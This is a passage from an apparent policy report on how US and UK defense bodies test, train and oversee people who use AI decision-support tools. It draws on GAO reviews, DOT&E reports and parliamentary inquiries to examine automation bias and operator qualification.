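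The paperwork argument weakens as the tools are put to more uses. Collins reports that Google's product on the platform performs "administrative tasks", and gives as an example risk assessments that guide operational planning. A commander could decide to cross a river because of such an assessment. The department has also placed experts from a GenAI.mil task force in the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps to cut workflows "from days to minutes". Several people usually see a job that takes two days, and one of them may notice a wrong number, but if the job takes ten minutes, the person who runs the tool may be the only one who checks it.

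Clerical work can matter as well. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official at the department, said that a short-staffed team used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and told him it was their best in five years. The team may well be right, but members of Congress use such reports to oversee the department, and a false figure is harder to catch when the report is well written. Collins mentions no check of the report for errors.

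Officers have always been responsible for what they sign, whether a computer or a captain drafted it. This is one reason a long AI course for every user would be excessive, but it is a weaker argument for light rules when AI drafts the plans. Officers spend years learning how captains make mistakes, and they can ask a captain where a number came from. A language model may produce a fluent explanation for an invented number. The department has also made the human operator and the chain of command responsible for lawful use, so it has reason to make sure they can do what it expects of them.

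The objection about changing models is somewhat valid for a qualification on a particular product, but less so for one that tests whether planners can find planted errors in distances, unit strengths and sources. Such errors would still be worth finding after the department switched models, although the examples would need updating as the models improved and their mistakes became harder to see.

A strict rule for a few posts could also take less staff time than a light rule for everyone. Requiring a half-day assessment for 10,000 people whose AI-assisted work goes to commanders as plans, targets or risk assessments would take about 40,000 hours, a small fraction of the time needed to give every GenAI.mil user a 45-minute class. The clerk could keep drafting emails without taking the assessment. Chiefs of staff could enforce the rule even if the platform can't distinguish an email from a plan,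 because they know who briefs the commander and could refuse to let anyone present an AI-drafted plan before passing.

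## Testing whether people and AI tools work well together

To find out whether a planner makes better decisions with an AI tool than without it, somebody has to test the planner and the tool together. Finding errors planted in a sample draft is a useful skill, but it doesn't show that the tool improves the planner's decisions.

### Three tests of one tool

There are three ways to test AI decision support, and a good result on one says little about the others:

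- A model test runs the software by itself on cases with known answers and counts how often it is right.
- A system test puts the whole product where people will use it, with the real network, data and operators, and checks whether it works there.
- A decision test gives the same cases to people with the tool and to similar people without it, and compares their decisions.

Suppose a headquarters is considering a tool that checks whether a planned route is safe for tanks. Testers prepare 100 routes, ten of which cross a bridge that is too weak. These are the invented results:

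| Who checks the routes | Unsafe routes caught (of 10) | Safe routes wrongly rejected (of 90) | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 9 | 8 | 91 |
| Tool alone | 6 | 1 | 95 |
| Officers with the tool | 7 | 1 | 96 |

The tool does well on the model test, since it gets 95 routes right and the officers get 91. It also passes the system test. It runs on the headquarters' laptops, it checks a route in two minutes instead of 20, and the officers like it.

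For the decision test, the headquarters requires officers to approve no more unsafe routes with the tool than without it. The tool fails because officers using it let three weak bridges through, compared with one when they worked alone. Officers working alone had opened the bridge survey for every route, but with the tool they opened the survey only when something looked odd, so they caught just one of the four weak bridges that the tool had missed.

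Their total score still rose because they rejected fewer good routes. This is a real benefit, since a needless detour can delay a battalion by hours. But a tester who reported only the total would have recommended the tool, even though most commanders would not accept two more tank columns on failing bridges in exchange for fewer detours.

The test also included only ten unsafe routes, so the difference between nine and seven could be luck. The headquarters should run many more cases before it rejects the tool.

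A tool could also do badly on a model test but work well with officers. It might raise many false alarms, but if it showed the bridge's weight limit beside each warning, officers could dismiss the false alarms quickly and might catch all ten weak bridges.

The results of a decision test run before fielding may not stay valid for long. Officers in a trial know they are being watched and are not yet used to relying on the tool. Six months later, they may check its recommendations less, or the vendor may have replaced the model. Repeating the test requires records of what the tool recommended and what the officers did, but in 2025 some project officials could not tell GAO whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment.

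### Better than a person, or better for a person

GAO reported in its February 2022 review of AI for weapon systems that the Defense Department's AI work for warfighting focused largely on recognizing targets, making uncrewed vehicles more autonomous, and recommending actions to operators, such as where to move troops or which weapon is best placed to counter a threat. The Navy, for example, was developing a decision support system to help operators plan and carry out undersea missions. Most of the department's warfighting AI work was still in research and development.

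According to an Army publication cited in the review, an AI model should reach an agreed level of performance and do better than the people who normally do the job before it is considered ready for basic use. A translation model, for example, would have to beat the analysts who translate the same documents. This standard is sensible for software that replaces a person, but it is the wrong comparison for software that only advises, and the route checker would meet it by 95 to 91.

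Companies that buy AI seem to use similar measures. For a June 2023 review, GAO asked about 90 companies how they acquire AI and heard from 13, including Amazon, Bank of America and Anduril. Representatives of one company said it was critical to measure how productively a tool delivers its outputs compared with the practice it replaces. This measure at least takes the old way of working into account, but a planning cell that approved ten times as many routes a day would score very well on it even if the bridges on those routes were unsafe.

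The clearest example of a useful comparison comes from outside the military. The Department of Veterans Affairs had paid for software that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. It retired the software in January 2023 after officials compared it with existing tools and decided that it did not improve on them enough to justify the cost, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The officials did not write down what they had learned, though the department was buying other AI for suicide prevention.

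Maven was one of the four defense purchases in the same review. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs it, told GAO that the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get it quickly. They then found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They have since tried several vendors on small contracts before making larger commitments, and are adding metrics and requirements for model performance to the next contracts.

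This should make model tests of Maven much better. But Maven identifies potential targets for people to assess, so the outcome also depends on how well they do that. If analysts accept 98 of every 100 candidates, the model may be excellent, or the analysts may not have time to check them. Measuring only the model can't show which is true, and the changes that officials described to GAO do not include a measure of the analysts' decisions.

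### Too little trust and too much

In the 2022 review, GAO mainly discussed users' hesitancy to trust AI tools. It listed questions that users may need to be able to answer before they trust a recommendation, including why the software chose one option over another and when it fails. According to department documents, users may distrust a tool if nobody can explain simply what it does and how to use its output.

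Officials from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees the testing of military systems under realistic conditions, told GAO that the complexity and vulnerabilities of AI make it hard for testers to understand a system's decisions. If testers don't know when a planning tool fails, the people who write its manual and training course won't know either.

Navy officials added that AI is of limited benefit if operators still have to do all of its work by hand. This is a serious objection to the simplest remedy for the route checker, which is to order officers to open the bridge survey for every route. That would probably restore their catch rate, but they would lose most of the time they had saved. The headquarters could use a decision test to look for a compromise. It might have one group open the survey only for routes with older bridges, then count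 the weak bridges the group missed and the minutes it spent.

One company in the 2023 review raised the opposite concern, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, as happened with the route checker. The company's representatives told GAO that warning users about the bias may improve results, because a user may pause and consider whether to trust the machine over their own judgment.

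The advice is easy to follow and would be easy to include in a training course, but it is one company's opinion, and GAO reports no measurement to support it. An officer might stop to think and still approve the bad route. Testers could check whether the warning helps by giving it to half of the officers in a trial.

### Testing as an option

By the time of the 2022 review, the department had begun building tools for testing AI. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had drafted a testing framework in July 2020 and was arranging contracts to let any component buy testing services, including analysis of an AI system's recommendations. A separate project to turn the AI Ethical Principles into testable requirements had no estimated completion date.

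The department did not plan to require any component to use these testing tools. Center officials told GAO that they wanted to attract users with simple, widely available tools and didn't want to stifle the services' existing expertise. Their reasoning has some merit, since the Navy probably knows more than a central office about testing software for undersea warfare. But a component without such expertise could also ignore the tools. GAO considered it too early to assess the department's efforts and made no recommendations.

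Purchasing rules could have required some testing, but in 2023 the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. An Army official told GAO that Army commands could therefore approach AI purchases as they saw fit.

GAO sorted the companies' advice into five groups of factors, one of which was testing and evaluation. Companies recommended making a vendor prove its concept before the buyer commits much money, and testing again after deployment in case the model has become less reliable. Two companies said that they sometimes withheld their performance metrics from vendors at first, and that their own experts examined the results. Another group, on planning for the future, included AI training for users.

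GAO recommended that the department write guidance on acquiring AI, drawing on these factors "as appropriate", and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then write their own. The department agreed. In its latest updates, from 2025, GAO lists the recommendation to the department as partially addressed and those to the services as open. The Navy and the Air Force said they would issue their guidance after the CDAO published an AI strategy. Even when finished, the guidance might not require a decision test, because most of the companies' advice on testing is about the product and the vendor.

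In GAO's 2026 review, officials at all five agencies, which buy AI without such rules, said they had trouble choosing methods for testing it, both before and after awarding a contract. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which helps set technical standards for the government, said that well-defined universal tests don't exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex.

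To save time, staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to get a tool that helped communities write disaster plans, but the contract's terms did not let them require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Staff also noticed that the model in another tool, which assessed storm damage from aerial images, was poor at distinguishing types of dwellings. They told the vendor but kept no record, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere may not have learned of the problem. Similarly, one military headquarters could discover that its planning tool misjudges bridges after a flood, and another could buy the tool without hearing about the problem.

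The Department of Defense had no rule on recording such lessons either, but it agreed to GAO's recommendation to introduce one.

White House budget office guidance from April 2025 is more specific. It encourages agencies to test AI before awarding a contract and says they should be able to evaluate it regularly afterwards. Independent evaluations should use data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resembles the data the system will handle in use. This makes it harder for a vendor to tune its product to the test. As GAO summarizes it, though, the guidance covers how the AI system performs, and an agency could follow all of it without testing the system with users.

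### What these reviews examined

None of the three reviews set out to examine how well users perform with AI:

| Review | What GAO set out to examine | Main evidence | Users' performance in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, February 2022 | The status of AI for warfighting, and how the department was dealing with the difficulties | Documents, and officials from more than 20 defense organizations | No |
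| GAO, June 2023 | How companies buy AI, and whether the department had guidance that reflected their practice | 13 companies, defense officials and documents | No |
| GAO, April 2026 | How agencies buy AI, what they find hard, and whether they are ready to share lessons | 13 purchases and 44 contracts and agreements at four agencies | No |

The reviews therefore can't show that the department fails to test its users, because some unit may have run a good trial that GAO had no reason to ask about.

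The DoD IG also examined Maven in a January 2022 report, which again concerned the department's dealings with its vendors. According to Inside Defense, the review was meant to determine whether three organizations had monitored the project's contracts in line with federal and defense rules.

### What the operational testers report

DOT&E is a more natural place to look for tests of people and software together. In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Carroll Quade, then performing the duties of the director, wrote that "hardware and software alone cannot accomplish missions". He argued that the department's plans to use AI extensively made it more important than ever to measure the usability of its systems and the workload, fatigue and frustration of operators.

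This is strong official support for including people in the test, but it doesn't call for a decision test. Quade wrote that surveys are often the only way to evaluate these matters, and he promised to promote better survey design. Surveys are a good way to find out whether planners are exhausted, but not whether they are right. The officers with the route checker, for example, would have rated it highly.

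Other plans in the DOT&E report could help more. The office supports design of experiments, a set of statistical methods for getting as much information as possible from a small number of trials. Testers would need these methods to decide how many officers to recruit for a decision test, which routes to give them and who should have the tool. DOT&E also wants to build diagnostics into software so that problems show up early. One useful diagnostic would be a log of how often planners change a draft. The office had earlier sponsored research on testing AI, led by Freeman and Kerr at Virginia Tech (*Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems*, 2024).

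To shorten testing, the office plans to combine contractor, developmental and operational testing as far as possible, and to use data from early versions already in the field. This could let planners try a tool while its designers can still change it cheaply. But program managers in a hurry might offer the contractor's model tests as a substitute for a trial with real planners. Much will depend on the testing policies and manuals, which DOT&E says it and its partners will overhaul.

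The annual report has no entry with Maven in its title among its department-wide and Army programs. It does cover the Global Command and Control System and the Army's Command Post Computing Environment, so the office does look at headquarters software. The missing title is weak evidence that Maven went untested, because testers could cover it within another program or report on it separately. It also doesn't show that nobody has measured the training, workload or trust of Maven's users. GenAI.mil launched ten weeks after fiscal 2025 ended, too late for this edition.

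### Whether anyone must test the users

Directive 3000.09 comes close to requiring an evaluation for some autonomous weapons, since it requires a demonstration of human judgment before fielding. But it does not specify what counts as a demonstration. Officials might accept a crew halting one engagement during an exercise, even if nobody has measured how often crews fail to catch a wrongly chosen target.

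For a planning tool, the AI Ethical Principles apply instead. The "Reliable" principle calls for testing the safety, security and effectiveness of AI within its defined uses and throughout its life. Because it describes testing the AI capability, a program office could claim to have met it by testing only the model, though one could reasonably argue that a planning tool is effective only if planners decide better with it. Hicks's 2021 memorandum adds a testing framework that draws on user feedback, but this feedback records what users think of a tool, not how well they decide with it.

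In its three reviews, GAO identified no rule requiring anyone to test the decisions of people who use AI decision support, but it was not looking for one. The department's general testing policies or a service's own regulations may contain such a rule, and the House subcommittee's draft for fiscal 2027 could lead to one. Without a rule, the program office that buys the tool and the commander who puts it to use decide whether anyone tests the officers in a planning cell.

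## Parliamentary inquiries in the United Kingdom and elsewhere

Two British parliamentary committees examined military AI between 2023 and 2025. A House of Lords committee studied AI in weapons and how people would keep control of it. The House of Commons Defence Committee studied whether the country had the companies and skills to develop and use defense AI. Both inquiries are relevant to an officer who has to judge an AI-drafted plan, because approving the plan is a form of human control and judging it well takes skill.

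### The British principles

The Ministry of Defence published its Defence AI Strategy in June 2022, along with a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, that contains five ethical principles for AI, including human centricity, responsibility and understanding. The principles apply to AI throughout defense, including planning tools as well as weapons.

In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, the Ministry of Defence (2024) explained responsibility to mean that accountability for military effects "can never be delegated to a machine". It did not restate the principle on understanding, but it said that people who work with AI must know enough about a system's capabilities and limitations to work with it "confidently, effectively and responsibly". A planner who doesn't know that the tool relies on old bridge surveys would presumably fall short of this standard,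 though the ministry didn't specify how much understanding is enough.

The British human-judgment principle commits the ministry to "meaningful human control", which it says it achieves through "context-appropriate human involvement", so a high-speed air-defense system might act more autonomously than would be acceptable in a city. In March 2024 James Cartlidge, then the minister for defense procurement, gave the example of Phalanx, a naval gun that can fire at incoming munitions by itself once the crew has switched it on. He counted setting the gun's parameters and switching it on as human involvement, according to the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2024), the transcript of a hearing with ministry leaders.

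In its reply to the Lords, the ministry defined human involvement as occurring at the points in a system's life where "authorised, suitably qualified and experienced people exercise judgement" to influence, direct or limit what the system does. This ties judgment to qualification more closely than the American principles do. The definition matters for training because, under it, an unqualified officer who approves an AI-drafted plan has not supplied the human involvement that the policy calls for.

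An auditor could use this definition as a criterion by listing the points at which a person is supposed to intervene, asking what qualifies someone to act at each one, and checking the records of the people who did. The word "suitably" is a weakness, since a headquarters could decide that any officer of the right rank is suitable.

### What the Lords heard about over-reliance

The House of Lords set up its AI in Weapon Systems Committee in January 2023. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that sent in one of the submissions.

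On May 25, 2023, the Bishop of Coventry, who was chairing the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that day, told three researchers that he sometimes followed his car's navigation system even when he doubted it. He asked whether a similar "bias to believe" was a big concern in AI weapons, and what people might do about it. The transcript, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), discusses the problem more fully than the committee's recommendations do.

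Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton saw three difficulties with human control. A machine may decide in less than a second, too fast for a person working beside it to keep up. People who use automation for a long time become complacent. He said drone pilots get tired, leave low-risk decisions to the machine, and are then unprepared when a high-risk situation arises. Machines also shape people's preferences without people realizing it, as shopping and streaming sites do.

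Complacency is probably the most serious of the three for a planning cell. If a tool drafts 60 sound supply plans in a row, checking the 61st will feel like a waste of time, even though that plan may be the one that includes a river crossing. A course before first use can do little more than warn officers, because the complacency develops after the course. Officers would need refresher training or occasional tests with planted errors.

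Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research agreed that over-reliance was a problem but said that "we can design for that". Designers could make a system alert its user when it is uncertain, or when a situation differs from those in its training data. Over time the user would develop "calibrated trust", knowing what the machine can and cannot do and when to step in.

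This remedy depends on the alerts being reliable. Ramchurn told the same hearing that an AI system may not correctly recognize the situation it is in. If a planning tool classified a flooded road as dry, it would not raise an alert about the flooding, and officers who had learned to trust the alerts might check the road less carefully than before.

Van Diggelen suggested "prior control" for weapons that act too fast for a person to intervene. People decide in advance what the machine must do if certain events occur, which gives them more time to think. But they have to anticipate how the fighting may develop and how the machine will behave, so they need at least as much training as someone who watches the machine in real time.

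Lord Triesman, a mathematician who had run a trading floor at an investment bank, asked whether machines might be training people. His traders had not seemed to understand the algorithms deeply, yet they settled very quickly on particular solutions. Ramchurn agreed there was a risk of machines guiding people in ways that don't suit the situation.

Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told* reports that other witnesses told the Lords even limited autonomy would create opportunities for automation bias. It also reports that Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, said faster operations could put compliance with the laws of war at risk if operators cannot monitor and intervene. In another UK Parliament transcript, a questioner asked a witness what "training burden", "command burden" or "human competence burden" effective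 human control might place on the armed forces.

The three researchers gave the bishop their expert opinion, but no figure for how often operators accept a machine's mistakes. Their evidence does show that the committee knew about over-reliance at least six months before it reported.

### What the Lords recommended and how the ministry replied

The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on December 1, 2023, and the ministry answered all 36 of its conclusions and recommendations the following February. The ones that bear on users are these:

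| Subject | What the Lords asked for | What the ministry answered |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Embed human control at every stage of a system's life, above all in selecting and attacking targets | It is already committed to this, with controls that vary by system and use |
| Operators' training | Before people use an autonomous weapon, teach them how it works, where its limits are, how to exercise human agency and how to comply with the law | It agrees, though operators are unlikely to need an engineer's technical knowledge |
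| Over-reliance | No separate recommendation | No separate answer |
| Testing | Develop standards for testing autonomous weapons that include human-machine interaction | It will review its testing policies, including ways to assess whole human-AI teams |

In *Aspiration vs reality* (UK Parliament, 2023), the online summary of its report, the committee listed operators' training among the factors that determine whether human control is sufficient, along with the system's complexity and transparency and where and for how long it operates. On this view, the same weapon could be under sufficient control with one crew but not with another.

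The recommendation on training comes closest to dealing with over-reliance, since it would give operators the "confidence and capacity to override decisions where necessary". But an officer with the authority and confidence to reject a plan will still approve a bad one if nothing about it looks wrong. Several witnesses had told the Lords about this problem, but the Lords made no recommendation on it, so the ministry didn't have to say what it would do.

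The ministry gave a fairly strong answer on training, writing that "proper training is essential before personnel operate or are given operational command of" autonomous weapons. This makes training a condition of use for commanders as well as operators. The statement would become a training requirement if the ministry put it into an order, specified a course and named the posts it applied to.

The ministry also pointed to two promises in the 2022 strategy: to explore a distinct skill set or trade for an "AI-enabled military operator", and to introduce "clear and auditable processes" for licensing military AI operators and recertifying them routinely, "where appropriate". Such a license would be a better qualification requirement than most, because recertification could catch the complacency that Ramchurn described. A targeting officer might have to find planted errors every year to keep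 the license, for example, and an auditor could count the officers whose licenses had lapsed.

In February 2024, 20 months after the strategy, the ministry was still "exploring options". It mentioned the operator trade twice in its reply, and the second time it said the trade would "potentially" include licensing and certification. Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, called AI in weapons "a fast-moving subject" when he opened the Lords' debate on the report on April 19, 2024, according to Hansard (2024), the official record of Parliament.

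Another of the ministry's answers makes its promise on training harder to enforce. The Lords asked for official definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, but the ministry refused because it feared that campaigners would treat any definition as the starting point for a ban. It therefore agreed to train everyone who uses an autonomous weapon without defining which weapons are autonomous. If an auditor asked a regiment which operators it had trained, and the regiment replied that it had no autonomous weapons, the auditor would have no official definition to check that claim against.

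The ministry's worry about a ban may be reasonable, but the ministry could have dealt with the training problem separately. An annually updated list of systems whose users must be trained would not commit the government to any position in international negotiations.

The Lords' definition of a partially autonomous weapon might also have covered some decision-support tools, because it included systems with some decision-making autonomy in "critical functions" such as identifying and classifying targets. Software that picks out likely targets for an analyst could arguably qualify if lawyers treated it as part of a weapon system. A tool that drafts a route for a supply convoy would not qualify, and neither the Lords' recommendation on training nor the ministry's agreement covers its users.

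The ministry addressed users more broadly in its response to a recommendation about pay. The Lords had complained that the ministry offered AI specialists about half of what companies did. After describing its recruitment plans, the ministry added that it also needed to improve AI skills throughout defense, among senior leaders and buyers as well as frontline operators. This group would include the planning officer, but the ministry did not set a course, a date or a standard for any of them.

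### A planning tool in Estonia

The ministry cited Spring Storm, a 2021 exercise in Estonia, as evidence that it involved users closely in research and development. Soldiers from the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried out a machine-learning engine that processed complex data to speed up planning and decisions. The engine closely resembles the tool in the planning cell, so the army had soldiers using this kind of software well before most of the policy existed.

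It is weaker evidence that anybody tested the soldiers' judgment. The ministry did not report whether the brigade made better plans with the engine, or how often soldiers corrected it. The ministry may have measured both and left them out because its point was about involving users.

The ministry went further on testing, promising to review its policies on testing AI, including "socio-technical factors relating to assuring and assessing whole human-AI teams", together with their training, processes and precautions. It also recognized that when people change how or where they use a system, the model may need updating and retesting. Any resulting rule could require evaluation of users as well as software, but in February 2024 the ministry had promised only to review standards and update them "as necessary".

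The Lords had also asked the ministry to compare autonomous weapons with human-operated ones, taking human fallibility into account. The ministry answered that its research would look at where AI can outperform people, but its priority was to get the best from people and machines together. It expected to measure the effects on workload, personnel and training as well as performance on the task. For decision support, this is a better starting point than asking whether the software outperforms an officer working alone.

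### Who checks the ministry

The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, set up in 2021, has members from defense, universities, industry and civil society. It advises on the principles and the policies that put them into practice. The Lords found that the panel's advice was not transparent enough and asked the ministry to publish the panel's membership, agendas and minutes, along with an annual report. They also asked for the panel to review how the principles work in armed conflict.

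The ministry accepted that it had "more to do" and promised to publish the minutes of the panel's six meetings. It said the panel's terms were already wide enough to cover armed conflict, and that it was looking at whether independent experts could examine sensitive uses of AI. The ministry describes the panel as independent, but the panel's chair is the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants.

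At its September 2023 meeting, the panel considered a report by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body outside the ministry. The report examined how three of the ministry's research projects had understood and tried to apply the ethical principles. Its purpose and limits are similar to those of GAO's survey of ten American projects. Research projects usually have few operational users, so a good result would mostly show that developers had taken the principles seriously.

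The Lords also wanted an independent committee to overhaul how the ministry buys AI and to recommend how to monitor systems after deployment, with "regular independent AI auditing". The ministry said it would look at ways to bring outside expertise into its oversight of AI, "potentially including an independent body", but did not commit to regular audits. Even if it had, an audit of procurement would probably have examined contracts and software before examining how operators were trained.

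### What the Commons committee found on skills

The Commons inquiry began on December 14, 2023, according to Parliament's records, two weeks after the Lords reported. A sub-committee of the House of Commons Defence Committee received 22 written submissions and held hearings in February and March 2024. The general election that July interrupted the work, and the new Defence Committee finished it using the evidence already collected. It published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* on January 10, 2025.

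The inquiry's terms of reference covered the ministry's priorities, the strengths of British industry, and how to help AI companies work with the armed forces, so the committee's chapter on skills is mostly about specialists. Toby Breckon, a computer scientist at Durham University, told the sub-committee that relatively few British graduates in his field go into defense. Companies and universities offer them more freedom to publish and more flexible work, and companies often pay much better.

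The ministry had introduced a pay framework that could give some civil servants in data and technology jobs up to £18,000 more a year. Witnesses supported "zig-zag" careers, in which specialists move between the military and private companies. The committee recommended industry placements, clear career paths for AI specialists, and recruitment campaigns, including some for reservists.

The committee's most serious finding about skills was that there was "very limited information" on what the ministry thought it needed. The ministry had appointed a lead for AI talent and skills in June 2024 and was developing the skills framework promised in the 2022 strategy. As in the United States, officials were trying to improve a workforce they had not fully described. The committee asked the ministry to map the sector's skills and shortages.

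The committee covered ordinary users in two pages on what it called the ministry's "AI-awareness". Witnesses said people across defense needed "basic AI literacy", enough to see how the technology might disrupt or help their work, but didn't have to be technical experts. Two described the ministry's knowledgeable people as "pocket experts" working in separate parts of the organization. RAND Europe, a research institute, observed that technical knowledge was concentrated in the ministry's science laboratory and its AI center, while the people who decide what to buy worked elsewhere.

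In its 2022 strategy, the ministry had promised to "mandate" that senior leaders have a "foundational and strategic understanding" of AI, which gave the committee a clear test. Paul Lincoln, then the second permanent secretary, told the sub-committee in March 2024 that about 40 military and civilian leaders, including three-star and four-star officers, had joined a digital learning program. The program had held six sessions, one of them on AI.

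The committee concluded that the ministry had begun to offer AI training but that it was "very limited" and did not reflect AI's importance to defense. This is the closest either British inquiry comes to an audit finding about users, with a criterion (the promise in the strategy) and a condition (one session for about 40 people). It is evidence about users because senior commanders approve plans and targets. But the single session shows only how much instruction the leaders had, not what they understood, and some may already have known a good deal.

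The committee recommended giving AI a larger share of professional military education, the courses that officers take as they advance. This could do more for users than optional sessions, because officers must take many of these courses. The committee's stated aim was for current and future leaders to understand AI's impact on defense and "learn how to better exploit it". A college could meet that aim with lectures on drones and data in Ukraine, without any exercise in which officers look for mistakes in an AI-drafted plan.

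The House of Commons Defence Committee published *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025) on April 4, 2025, twelve weeks after its own report. The committee's recommendations on skills called for a map of shortages, better careers for specialists and more AI in officers' education. The committee did not ask the ministry to train, qualify or test the users of any particular tool, so accepting those recommendations in full would not have obliged the ministry to do so.

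### What fell between the two inquiries

Emma Lewell-Buck, who had chaired the sub-committee, presented the report to the House of Commons on January 13, 2025. According to Hansard's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025), she began by explaining that it was "not focused on the ethical questions" because the Lords had already studied them in depth. The report likewise says that the sub-committee had agreed not to duplicate the Lords' work and did not invite evidence on how to use AI in a "safe, reliable and accountable way".

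This was a sensible way to save time, since the Lords had just spent most of a year on those questions. But whether a user can judge an AI system's output is a question of both ethics and skill. The Lords recommended training in judgment for people who use autonomous weapons. The Commons committee recommended wider AI literacy but left out the evidence most likely to have led it to ask what that literacy was for. The first recommendation doesn't cover an army planner who uses decision support, and the second would give that planner only general knowledge.

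The ministry used "suitably qualified and experienced people" to mean those who exercise judgment over an AI system, including its operators and commanders, but the Commons report uses "Suitably Qualified and Experienced Persons" to mean the specialists whom defense has trouble recruiting. In its skills chapter, the Commons committee discussed the difficulty of hiring people to build the software rather than asking the ministry what makes a commander suitably qualified to approve an AI-generated target.

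The sub-committee had a chance to connect the two subjects when Cartlidge, Lincoln and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy head of the UK's Strategic Command, gave evidence on March 19, 2024. The same three had answered questions from the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee in September 2023. Sarah Atherton, a Conservative member, asked Cartlidge what meaningful human control meant and how he could build it into future purchases such as a new combat aircraft. He answered with the phrase about context-appropriate involvement and the example of Phalanx. He did not mention training, and Atherton moved on to how the ministry organizes its AI work.

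She then asked whether the ministry had the resources and skills to keep up. "The easy answer is no," Copinger-Symes replied. He described the shortage as a national and probably a Western problem, and spoke about reservists, apprenticeships and careers that move in and out of industry. These measures address a shortage of specialists, but more apprentices who can write software would not help an infantry officer notice that an AI-drafted plan had put two units on the same road.

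Soon afterwards Lincoln told the sub-committee that the ministry was working on operational planning, "assisted decision making" and large language models. The sub-committee could then have asked who would use these tools and what those users would have to know first, but the next question was about scattered expertise, progress toward an "AI-ready" ministry and senior leaders' understanding.

Asked about readiness, Lincoln said the ministry defined it internally as the point at which it could spread AI quickly, "from specialist user to widespread adoption". He said that people, processes, technology and data all had to be ready, and that the ministry had met 93 percent of its digital strategy's milestones in the previous year. The Defence Committee noted in its report that, a year before the hearing, the Commons Public Accounts Committee had found that the ministry lacked a delivery plan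 for measuring progress on that strategy. Milestones can show whether a cloud service opened on time, but Lincoln gave none for how well users judge AI output.

The exchange came closest to a qualification requirement when Mark Francois, another Conservative member, described a colleague's idea of sending everyone involved in procurement on a single course at Shrivenham, where the military has its main staff college. They would not return to work until they passed. Francois asked whether there was merit in this and in moving faster generally, and Cartlidge answered, "Yes, absolutely." The idea covered only procurement, but the same rule would work well for officers who brief AI-drafted plans.

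The Commons committee's decision about ethics removed one likely way for over-reliance to come up, but it was only part of the reason for the gap. The Lords had left out most decision support before the Commons inquiry began, because they had chosen to study weapons. The Commons inquiry was mainly about industry, and it might have produced little about planners even if the committee had invited evidence on accountability.

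Two members of the Commons questioned the division of labor between the two committees when Lewell-Buck presented the report. Richard Foord, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether anyone would bring the committees' work together. Cartlidge, by then in opposition, urged the Commons committee not to ignore ethics because he wanted to protect the military's freedom of action from new definitions of autonomy. Lewell-Buck told Foord that the Commons committee had taken note of the Lords' report and wanted progress on AI to stay within an ethical framework, with "a human in the loop".

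That assurance does not resolve the question of training. Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow had told the Lords that a human "in the loop" can start or stop particular actions, while a human "on the loop" oversees the whole system. An officer could fill either role without ever having seen the tool fail.

Neither inquiry established whether users were required to be trained in judging AI output. The Lords recommended training for weapon operators, but did not report in any of their 36 conclusions and recommendations how many operators had received it. The Commons committee found that the training on offer was limited, but some unit could still have had a strict rule that the committee's witnesses never mentioned.

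### Joint Service Publication 936

In November 2024 the ministry issued its rules for dependable AI as Joint Service Publication 936, a policy document that covers both civilian defense staff and the armed forces. In its reply to the Lords, the ministry had described the document as the main way to put the ethical principles into practice and had expected to publish it in early 2024.

The ministry said that the publication would set out the "governance, accountabilities, processes and reporting mechanisms" that defense needed to carry out its policy, and would help teams and decision-makers make responsible choices about adopting AI. These descriptions do not mention users' training or competence. The rules may still cover them, because a section on accountabilities could make a commander answerable for whether staff have trained.

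The ministry also said the publication would contain both "direction and guidance". For a planning officer, whether the training content is direction or guidance matters more than how long it is. A direction that nobody may use a planning tool operationally without passing an assessment would be a qualification requirement, whereas guidance that commanders should consider their staff's AI skills would give an auditor very little to check.

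The reporting mechanisms could be equally important. If each headquarters had to report quarterly how many users of each tool were trained, the ministry could find the gaps itself. A statement that the headquarters had considered the ethical principles would not reveal those gaps, because it could be true even if half the planning cell were learning the software by trial and error.

The publication came too late for either inquiry to examine its effects. The Lords had reported almost a year earlier. The Commons sub-committee had finished its hearings eight months earlier. The committee updated some facts before publishing in January 2025, but its chapter on skills does not mention the new rules. Parliament or the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, could start a useful follow-up with the promise to license and recertify operators. They would ask which posts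 now need a license, how many people hold one, and what happens to those who fail.

### Work with allies

The ministry told the Lords about two joint efforts with other countries. The AI Partnership for Defense brings together 16 countries, including Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United States. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI in early 2024. Neither effort is a review of users, and the British evidence can't show what other countries require of their users.

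The NATO standard could help officers in a multinational headquarters, who may have to act on output from another country's software. If it certified only the software, a British planner could receive a certified Dutch tool and still not know when to distrust it. A standard that also specified what users must be able to do would let one ally ask another for proof that its users have those skills.

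The Commons committee recommended that the government discuss common positions on defense AI with its NATO allies and with Australia and the United States, its partners in the AUKUS security pact. It suggested that these could include a shared approach to the ethical use of autonomous technology and joint work on skills. The committee had not paired ethics with skills in this way for the ministry's own users.

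## What an audit can show about human judgment

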